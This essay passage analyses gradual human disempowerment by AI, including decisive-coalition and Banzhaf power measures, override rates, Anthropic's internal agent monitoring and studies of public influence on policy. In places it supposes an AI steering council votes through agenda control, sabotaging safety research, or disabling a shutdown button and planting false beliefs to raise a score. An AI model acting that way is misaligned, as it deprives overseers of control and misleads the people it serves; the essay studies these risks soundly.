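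Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to address such problems by following countries over a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries in history or culture could not produce the result. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

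Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They point out that no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did so in 1949, so data from most of the two centuries could not show oil's effects. They also object that Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries without a comparison group. Even if most patients in a drug trial recover, we learn little about the drug unless we know how untreated patients did. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

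Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person counted as producers. The post-1980 difference also appeared in models that compared each country with itself.

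Their explanation is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s redirected it to governments. If they are right, oil had little effect on politics until it funded rulers directly, and a large effect afterwards. That supports the mechanism behind implicit alignment better than a correlation alone would. But many countries nationalised their oil at about the same time, so some other development of the period that affected oil producers in particular could be responsible for the political change.

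The comparison is less informative about established democracies. Andersen and Ross studied whether authoritarian countries became democratic, whereas the worry about AI in Europe or North America is that existing democracies would stop working. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, counts Norway and Botswana among the countries that have done well out of their resources. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

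AI income may also reach governments differently from oil income. If private companies earn the profits and governments tax them, rulers will depend on those companies and may end up answering to them more than to voters. The comparison with oil also understates how much AI could reduce governments' need for people. Oil states have still had to hire soldiers, officials and nurses, often from abroad, but AI might do those jobs.

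### Whom obedient systems obey

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity as a whole could hardly lose power if developers solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what their owners want. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than any human, that could warn them where competition was leading, and they are few enough to make a deal. The essay guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

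Kulveit replied that it matters whom the systems obey. A government's AI systems would probably serve the government as an institution, and the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Britain's tax office, for instance, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Making the systems serve a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

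A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne, so the example looks more like a takeover. Later monarchs did give up powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The essay's author also asked why leaders would not see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit and colleagues do not work through a case in their paper that answers his question.

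Mowshowitz thinks the argument also needs to assume that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because checking every decision is slow and competitors who skip the checks will win. He was responding partly to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, by Mowshowitz's account, assumed that people would own and therefore control every AI system. But owners who hand over decisions can still keep the proceeds. For example, an investor who lets an AI system manage a fund unsupervised can still withdraw the money, if the system is honest. So the dispute depends on whether people lose deliberate control when they stop being involved, as Kulveit and colleagues assume.

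The essay also makes the strongest case it can for the opposing view. It imagines about twenty AI companies selling systems that do not seek power but only partly serve their users. Anyone who wants to compete has to use these systems, even though more than 99% of their output goes to ends of no value to people. Buyers prefer flattering systems and adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement. The author found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that AI could stay half-aligned for long. Systems good enough to run an economy could also do huge amounts of research on their own flaws. They would either help fix those flaws or sabotage the research, and sabotage would bring back the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

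### Capital, votes and transfers

If AI systems earn no wages, all income from their work goes to whoever owns them. Imagine ten people who each earn 6 units in wages. One of them also owns all the capital, which brings in another 40, so total income is 100. After full automation, total income is 1,000 units, all from capital. People still receive 100% of the income, but nine of the ten receive nothing.

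The example fits the view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few people will probably end up with the power. For humanity's share of spending to fall, AI systems would have to own wealth or decide how to use it against their owners' interests, and the essay argues that the paper gives little explanation of why competition would lead to that. Whether a few people hold power or humans lose it altogether may matter little to the nine people with no income, but it affects the choice of remedy, because limits on how much anyone can own would do little if the owners lost control too.

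The first signs would probably look the same whether people were going to lose influence to AI systems or only to other people who use them. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. During that period, some people would lose influence to other people.

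People who lose their jobs to AI could still vote for a share of the income from automation. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, makes this point in response to the objection that its plan would speed up disempowerment. It argues that someone will receive the returns from automation, so governments can tax them and pay the people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on human work, since AI systems may have no clear preference for leisure. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper relies on people's power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues dispute that people can rely on this power, because they think votes have less influence when the state no longer needs the voters.

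*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that, instead of making annual payments, the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a lump sum. By law, people would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. A person with $500,000 earning 4% would have $20,000 a year without any further decision by the government.

Kulveit objected that ownership depends on the state to enforce it. The essay's author replied that this is already the case. A commenter defending Kulveit then pointed out that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This seems right, and it is a good reason to treat wages and capital as different kinds of security even when they provide the same income.

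Keeping a share of a fast-changing economy may also be difficult. England's landed families began the industrial revolution rich and powerful, but their wealth and power declined relative to those of manufacturers. AI advisers could help ordinary investors choose better, but only among the investments open to them. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

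### A poor starting point

Some critics reject the premise that institutions have broadly served people. Mowshowitz says the premise depends heavily on the word "broadly", and that institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want. He thinks societies have survived because they produce enough surplus to absorb the waste. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, defends a weak version of the premise by pointing out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

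Those trends are evidence of fit. They do not show that ordinary people's influence caused them, and the historical record suggests this influence was limited. But much of the influence people did have probably came from their work and the threat of revolt, and AI endangers that part. Bad institutions also make the claim about amplified harm more worrying, because AI would give an institution that already gains by exploiting people better tools for doing so.

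### AI on people's side

AI might also give people more influence than they have now. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend better forecasting, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. If a citizen has no time to read a 400-page bill, her delegate could read it, work out how it would affect her and respond to the public consultation. Forecasts of each policy's effects could help voters act before a policy causes harm.

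Companies and governments would have delegates too, and could spend more on them. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and sometimes she wins. If the quality of a legal argument came to depend on how much computing power each side could buy, the gap might be much wider. A company's systems could also work towards one goal, while millions of personal delegates followed different instructions. Public funding and rules on equal access could narrow the gap, but only if the state were still willing to help.

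A delegate also cannot strike on behalf of someone whose work nobody needs. It can improve voting and public debate, which may be enough if both remain effective after people lose the ability to withhold work and cooperation. If both have always depended on that ability, these improvements will replace only part of what people lose.

Some people think the problem can wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual danger gives people time to study it and to use AI against it, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may leave no second chance. Mowshowitz replies that "gradual" may mean only a few years. People would also have to give something up to reverse course. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company's board overrules its AI adviser and the share price plunges, because the adviser had the better business strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely keep the means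 to change course when they delegate decisions. This board kept them too, but its shareholders may not let it overrule the adviser again.

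## Measuring who makes the decisions

The board that overruled its AI adviser might never dare to do so again. The company's rules would stay the same, and the directors would still vote on every proposal. To tell whether they had lost influence, an observer would need to know whose agreement the company's decisions really depended on. Researchers have suggested several ways to measure this for boards, governments and economies, but they have collected little data so far.

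Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of indicators. In the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed material comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For the state, they would track the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. *Tracking AI Influence*, a later public dashboard based on this idea, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social life, along with recent news.

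These lists are a reasonable place to start, but most of the items measure what AI does rather than what people can no longer do. Laws were hard to read long before AI, so their difficulty doesn't by itself show that AI has displaced people. The results also depend on what counts as a decision. If AI systems place 999 orders for a company's supplies and the directors decide on one merger, AI makes 99.9% of the decisions but perhaps none of the important ones. Kulveit and colleagues specify "major" decisions, which helps, but someone still has to judge which decisions are major.

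### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts with the people who make decisions. The report, written for the American policy research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive between two options if the group picks the first whenever every member of the coalition prefers it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

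In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter by agreeing, but if one of them drops out, the other two can lose the vote. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the number of human and AI members in them. They also describe three ways AI could reduce human influence: human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement, and AI agenda control.

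Disenfranchisement means fewer people take part. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a matter, which used to take three people. Every minimal coalition is still all human, but only three such coalitions are now possible.

Enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. This is what happens to the ten minimal coalitions as AI takes over seats on the committee:

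| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, and the second removes three of the remaining four. People still have a majority at that point, but they can act without an AI member's consent only if all three agree. When AI takes a third seat, people can no longer decide anything by themselves. Counting seats would show a steady decline of one person at a time, even though most of the loss comes early.

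In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This definition alone does not imply that AI systems are in control and would have to decide to give power back, which is how Boudreaux describes the state in an interview in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). A committee that acts only by unanimous agreement also has exactly one minimal coalition, which contains all its members, and any of them can block a proposal. An absolute monarchy has one that contains only the monarch. The number of coalitions is therefore informative only alongside their size and composition.

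The human share of the minimal coalition can also mislead if the coalition's size is ignored. According to a summary of research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton", free of the checks that human officials provide. The minimal coalition in such a state might be 100% human but consist only of the president.

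Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making after losing it. The main difficulty in practice will be working out who belongs to a coalition. A committee has a known membership, but a decision on a benefit claim might involve a caseworker, software and a supervisor, and the organisation chart doesn't show whose refusal would block the decision.

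### How votes turn into power

The Banzhaf index gives each member of a voting body a share of the power, based on which combinations of members can win a vote. A member is critical to a winning combination if the combination would lose without that member. Each member's share is the number of combinations to which that member is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

In the committee of five, a member is critical when exactly two of the other four agree, which can happen in six ways. The total for all five members is 30, so each has 6/30, or 20%, of the power. Two AI members that vote independently together hold 40% of the power, the same as their share of the seats.

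If the two AI members always vote the same way, as two copies of one model might if they had the same information, they are in effect one member with two votes. The pair is then critical when one or two of the three humans side with it, which can happen in 3 + 3 = 6 ways. Each human is critical in two cases, when only the AI pair sides with her and when only the other two humans do. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the AI pair holds 6/12, or 50%, of the power, and each human's share falls from 20% to about 17%. If the humans voted by tossing coins, the pair would win seven times in eight, losing only when all three humans opposed it.

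John Banzhaf, the lawyer after whom the index is named, used it in 1965 to criticise the county board in Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, while one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes. The member with 21 votes could therefore never affect a result, despite having 18% of the total. Similarly, a rule that reserved a fifth of a body's votes for people might give them no influence over its decisions. Moon and Boudreaux's proposal is better in this respect because it concerns presence in decisive coalitions, and the member with 21 votes belonged to no minimal coalition (one that needs every member's votes to pass a proposal).

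The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it ignores persuasion. If one of the three humans on the committee habitually voted with the AI pair, those three votes would form a permanent majority. The AI systems would then hold all the power with 40% of the seats, and no measure based on the formal rules would show it.

### Choosing the options

Agenda control, the last of the three routes, requires no votes. Suppose three councillors must decide what to build on an empty site, and rank the options like this:

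| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Housing | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Housing |
| Carla | Park | Housing | School |

Ann and Carla prefer housing to the school, so housing wins that vote two to one. The school beats the park with votes from Ann and Ben, but the park beats housing with votes from Ben and Carla. Each option loses to another, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

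An AI assistant that prepares a shortlist of two can pick the winner by choosing which option to leave out. If it drops the park, housing wins; if it drops housing, the school wins; and if it drops the school, the park wins. All three councillors vote freely and honestly each time. The coalition measures also look perfect, because there are three minimal coalitions, each made up of two humans, and each councillor has a third of the power.

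The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a voting rule always ranks three or more options consistently, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options without regard to the rest, it must make one voter a dictator. Majority voting meets the other two conditions without a dictator, so it cannot always rank options consistently. It can produce cycles, which whoever controls the agenda can exploit.

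Agenda control is weaker without a cycle. If housing beat both of the other options, the assistant could stop it from winning only by leaving it off the list, and the councillors would probably ask why it was missing. Boudreaux worries that people may not know what AI has excluded. That seems most likely when there are too many options for anyone to read, which is also when an AI shortlist is most useful. A council could test for this by keeping every proposal, putting back a random sample of those the assistant dropped, and recording how often this changed the decision.

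### The range of goals within reach

Power can also be measured as the ability to attain many different goals, without counting votes or seats. Heitzig and Potham (2026) take this approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They intend the measure mainly as an objective for AI systems, but it is also useful on its own.

For each possible goal *g*, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that a person would attain it if she tried, reduced somewhat for any delay. Her power, in bits, is

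*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than doubtful ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, so four sure options give 2 bits. Eight options that each work half the time give log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, no more than two sure ones.

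The formula accounts for people's mistakes. In one standard model of an imperfect chooser, a person facing *k* options picks the one she wants with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2, she has 0.63 bits of power when there are two options and 1.09 bits when there are six. With twenty, she picks the one she wants only 28% of the time, and her power falls to 0.65 bits. An older measure, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, rates how strongly a person's actions could affect the state of the world. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI system maximising that measure would offer as many options as possible.

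To combine people's power into one figure, they use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum now runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality counts against the total. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, and *P* is 0. If one of them loses her last choice, her term alone becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and *P* is negative however powerful the other person becomes. A society in which a few people gained enormous power while others lost all of theirs would score badly, as it should if the concern is rule by a few.

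This measure and the coalition measures can give opposite results for the same town. If the town's AI manager makes every decision but builds whichever of eight things the residents ask for, the residents hold no seats and belong to no decisive coalition, but the goal-based measure gives them 3 bits of power. The goal-based measure seems more accurate in this case, because the residents still have influence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, as long as they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They rate agency from 0 to 1 but don't specify how to assess it.

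The 3 bits depend on the manager continuing to do as the residents ask. Heitzig and Potham's formula takes the AI system's behaviour as given. They acknowledge that an AI system built to raise the score would, in most versions of one simple model, disable a button that let people destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate.

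Another weakness is that the formula gives every goal the same weight, so a choice between sixteen breakfast cereals counts for 4 bits and a choice between war and peace for only 1. Anyone applying the measure to a society would have to decide which goals to include, and that decision could determine the result. Heitzig and Potham have tested the measure only on small theoretical examples and plan to develop ways of estimating it in larger settings.

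### AI in government decisions

Evidence about AI in government comes mostly from individual cases, which show what is possible but not how common it is.

In 2023 the 36 members of the city council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text and added ideas he had not asked for, including a deadline for the city to replace a meter. Moon and Boudreaux's measures would show no change, because a majority still needed 19 human councillors. But an AI system had shaped the law they voted on, and nobody would have known if Rosário had kept quiet. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI makes power illegible to the public in this way, though here the law was short and the councillors could read it before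 voting.

Governments have since announced larger plans. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help write and revise laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the United States housing department had used an AI tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and that staff had found cases where the tool misread the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be good enough.

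The nearest thing to an AI member of a government is Diella, a system that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the minister for public procurement. Rama kept legal responsibility for it, so Diella is formally his assistant, not a minister. Its power depends on how often he or his officials reject its recommendations.

In all these cases, a person makes the final decision, at least formally. The housing department's case is the most worrying because of its speed. One official reviewing 1,000 sections over ten eight-hour days would have had less than five minutes for each. Several officials would have had longer, but checking a regulation against the law it implements is slow.

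### When people overrule AI

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many different tasks an AI system handles. Override rates are the easiest of these to count, and they vary widely. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. The alerts came from simple programs and often warned about trivial risks, so the doctors were frequently right to ignore them.

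At the other extreme, Polish job centres began using a questionnaire and a scoring formula in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Critics suggested that staff lacked time, feared trouble from their supervisors or believed that the computer was objective. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against part of its legal basis.

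The Polish override rate suggests that officials approved recommendations without real scrutiny, but the rate alone can't establish that. Suppose officials review 10,000 recommendations and overrule 100. They could have caught all 100 of the system's mistakes, or caught only 5% of 2,000 mistakes and let 1,900 through. If officials overrule only bad advice, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch, so it is 1% in both cases (1% × 100% and 20% × 5%). A falling rate might likewise mean that the system has improved or that officials have stopped paying attention.

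Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. So even experts followed many bad suggestions, although they could see the image and were trained to judge it.

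An easier check is to have people record their own view before they see the AI system's. Boudreaux does something like this, setting out his ideas before he asks a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it offers. An organisation that kept both answers could see how often they differed and which one the final decision followed. If people rarely disagreed with the system and caught most planted errors, a low override rate would be good news, because they would still have influence but seldom need to use it.

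People can also move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Counting only approvals would suggest that they were losing control, which is probably wrong. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reports the fear that AI will reduce its users to thoughtless "approvers", but at least in this case, gaining skill seems to have made people less like that.

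### How much of its own development Claude leads

The most detailed figures on who does the work inside an organisation come from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

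Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

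Having Claude grade its own work is an obvious weakness. If 90% of the work is truly at level 3 or above, and the grader mistakes one in ten level 3 tasks for level 4, a measured 26% would correspond to a true figure of about 19%. But a constant error rate cannot easily explain the rise. It would also have inflated February's figure, which was below 1%, so it would fit only if few tasks had reached level 3 by then. The increase is probably real, but its size is less certain. Having people grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings would show how far to trust the 26% figure. Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside validation, as Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

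The word "leads" is also easy to misread. The scale rates how closely people direct a task, and choosing which tasks to do may be only a small part of the total. If one task in a hundred sets the direction for the other 99, Claude could lead 99% of the work while people kept the most important decision. If people lost that decision, the index would move by only one percentage point. The index is therefore a much better measure of how much human work has been replaced than of how much influence people have lost.

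Anthropic's figures on supervision bear more directly on who decides. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

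People could not have done this checking themselves. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours to check, a month's work for more than 17,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a milder version of the problem, in which human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

The block rate of one in 47,000 is as ambiguous as the override rate in the Polish job centres. It could mean that the agents almost never do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. People's influence over the agents now depends on how well they designed the monitors and on whether the 50 transcripts they read each week are the right ones.

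Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This finding concerns the speed of research, which people could in principle still direct just as firmly. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models alone, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid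 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

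## Measuring whether public opinion changes policy

Governments seldom grant the access needed to count who makes the decisions. Political scientists have mostly compared what the public wants with what the government does over hundreds of proposals instead.

### Agreement without influence

Policy can match public opinion (congruence) without public opinion moving policy (responsiveness). Congruence is a rough measure of fit, and responsiveness is a measure of influence. Here is an invented government that deals with four proposals:

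| Proposal | Majority view | Decision | Decision if the majority had held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a railway | For | Adopt | Adopt |
| Raise fuel tax | Against | Reject | Reject |
| Ban a pesticide | For | Adopt | Adopt |
| Close a hospital | Against | Reject | Reject |

The majority gets its way four times out of four and has no influence at all. Unfortunately, no real dataset contains the last column. Researchers instead check whether popular proposals become law more often than unpopular ones. The standard formula is

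Policy = α + β × Preferences + error,

where β is the estimate of responsiveness and α reflects how much policy there is regardless of opinion. Suppose α is −10 and β is 0.5. A proposal with 40% support then has a 10% chance of becoming law, and one with 80% support has a 30% chance. Opinion makes a large difference, although most popular proposals still fail.

But β is only a correlation. The government in the table adopts everything popular and rejects everything unpopular, so it would get the highest possible β while ignoring the public. To rule this out, researchers have to include in the analysis anyone else who might be causing the decisions.

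### The 1,779 proposals

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure whether public opinion changes policy. Gilens and his assistants had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and had checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people with the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for "economic elites".

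For interest groups, he counted how many powerful ones took each side and combined the counts as

ln(strongly for + ½ somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ somewhat against + 1).

If three groups strongly favor a proposal, two somewhat favor it and one strongly opposes it, the score is ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92. Because the score uses logarithms, an eleventh supporting group raises it less than a second one does.

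Gilens and Page first related policy to each influence alone, then put all three into one regression:

| | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The apparent influence of average citizens on policy almost vanishes once the regression accounts for what affluent people want. A proposal that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18% chance of becoming law, compared with 45% when four in five favoured it. With other influences held constant, the chance stayed near 30% however many average citizens favoured the proposal. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too, which they call "democracy by coincidence".

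Interest groups did not make up for this. The positions of business groups correlated slightly negatively with the views of average citizens, and even those of mass-membership groups had only a weak positive correlation. Congress and the president also tended to leave policy as it was, whoever wanted change. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

### Groups that mostly agree

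The main objection is that the middle and the affluent want nearly the same things. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.94 in the raw data, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. A regression can separate the two groups' influence only where their preferences differ, and majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The middle got its way on 47% of those. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?*, likewise found that the rich won more of these disagreements than the middle, but not significantly more.

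That near equality may partly reflect the fact that the middle more often defended the status quo in these disputes, and the status quo usually wins in Washington. A group that prefers existing policy can get its way half the time without having any influence on policymakers.

Gilens and Page also have a good answer to part of the objection. Correlation between two predictors makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, and the standard errors (the usual measure of imprecision) already reflect that loss of precision. Here they are 0.08 for both groups, small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. One weakness is that the result relies on a correction for survey error that affects both groups alike, such as error from a loaded question. Gilens and Page lower the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78 to remove this shared error. If they misjudged its size, the estimates would be off in ways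 the standard errors do not reflect.

Part of the dispute has been about whether to measure a group's influence over policy or its agreement with the results. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where middle-income and rich people want different things, policy ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that influence and agreement are distinct. He is right about the distinction, and Enns's finding is mostly about agreement.

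Enns's newer criticism is about influence. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. This invented example shows how:

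| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The affluent support proposals 1 and 2 more than the poor do, and the poor support 3 and 4 more than the affluent do. Within each pair, 20 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of success. Across all four proposals, support among the poor is unrelated to success, but support among the affluent is still related to it. Enns thinks Gilens mistook a pattern like this for evidence that policy ignores the poor.

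However, the example does not show that the poor have influence. The same four numbers exactly fit a rule under which officials respond only to the affluent and lean slightly against what the poor want. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a similar doubt in a blog post, *Is Government Policy Actually "Virtually Unrelated to the Desires..."?* (2026). He pointed out that Enns still finds proposals more likely to pass when the affluent prefer them more than others do, which sounds close to what Gilens had said. Enns answered that officials could hardly be tracking the difference between groups, since they have no data on it, so something else must explain the pattern.

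Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle which income group policy responds to. When he treats the public as a single group, he finds that policy follows its preferences, even after he allows for interest groups. This does not show whose preferences within the public matter.

Neither side can say much about the very rich, either. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might make together. Gilens and Page expected billionaires to have more influence than such families, which is plausible, but they did not measure billionaires' influence.

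The evidence therefore seems too weak to show either that ordinary Americans have almost no influence or that they have as much as anyone else.

### Thirty European countries

America has expensive campaigns and weak unions, so the rich might have less of an advantage elsewhere. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) tested this with about 3,000 proposals from surveys in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017. It measured congruence as the share of people in a group who got what they wanted. If 60% of poor people and 45% of rich people favour a proposal and the government rejects it, congruence is 40% for the poor and 55% for the rich.

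Five years after each survey, average congruence was 53.7% for the poorest fifth, 55.1% for the middle and 57.1% for the richest. The gap was small but appeared in most countries and in 92% of years. It was not significantly related to economic inequality, rules on campaign donations, union membership or turnout. If the American findings reflect a real advantage for the rich, American institutions probably don't fully explain it.

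Some of the gap may come from governments doing nothing. On average, 51.3% of low-income people and 48.0% of high-income people favoured the proposed changes in the surveys. A government that rejected every proposal would therefore match the preferences of 48.7% of low-income people and 52.0% of high-income people, a gap of 3.3 points, close to the 3.4 that Persson and Sundell found. European governments did adopt some proposals, so inaction cannot explain the whole gap. If they had adopted 30% of the proposals at random, the gap would have been 1.3 points. Persson and Sundell report that regressions, which measure responsiveness more directly, confirm the general pattern, but they do not claim to have shown causation.

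### The thermostat

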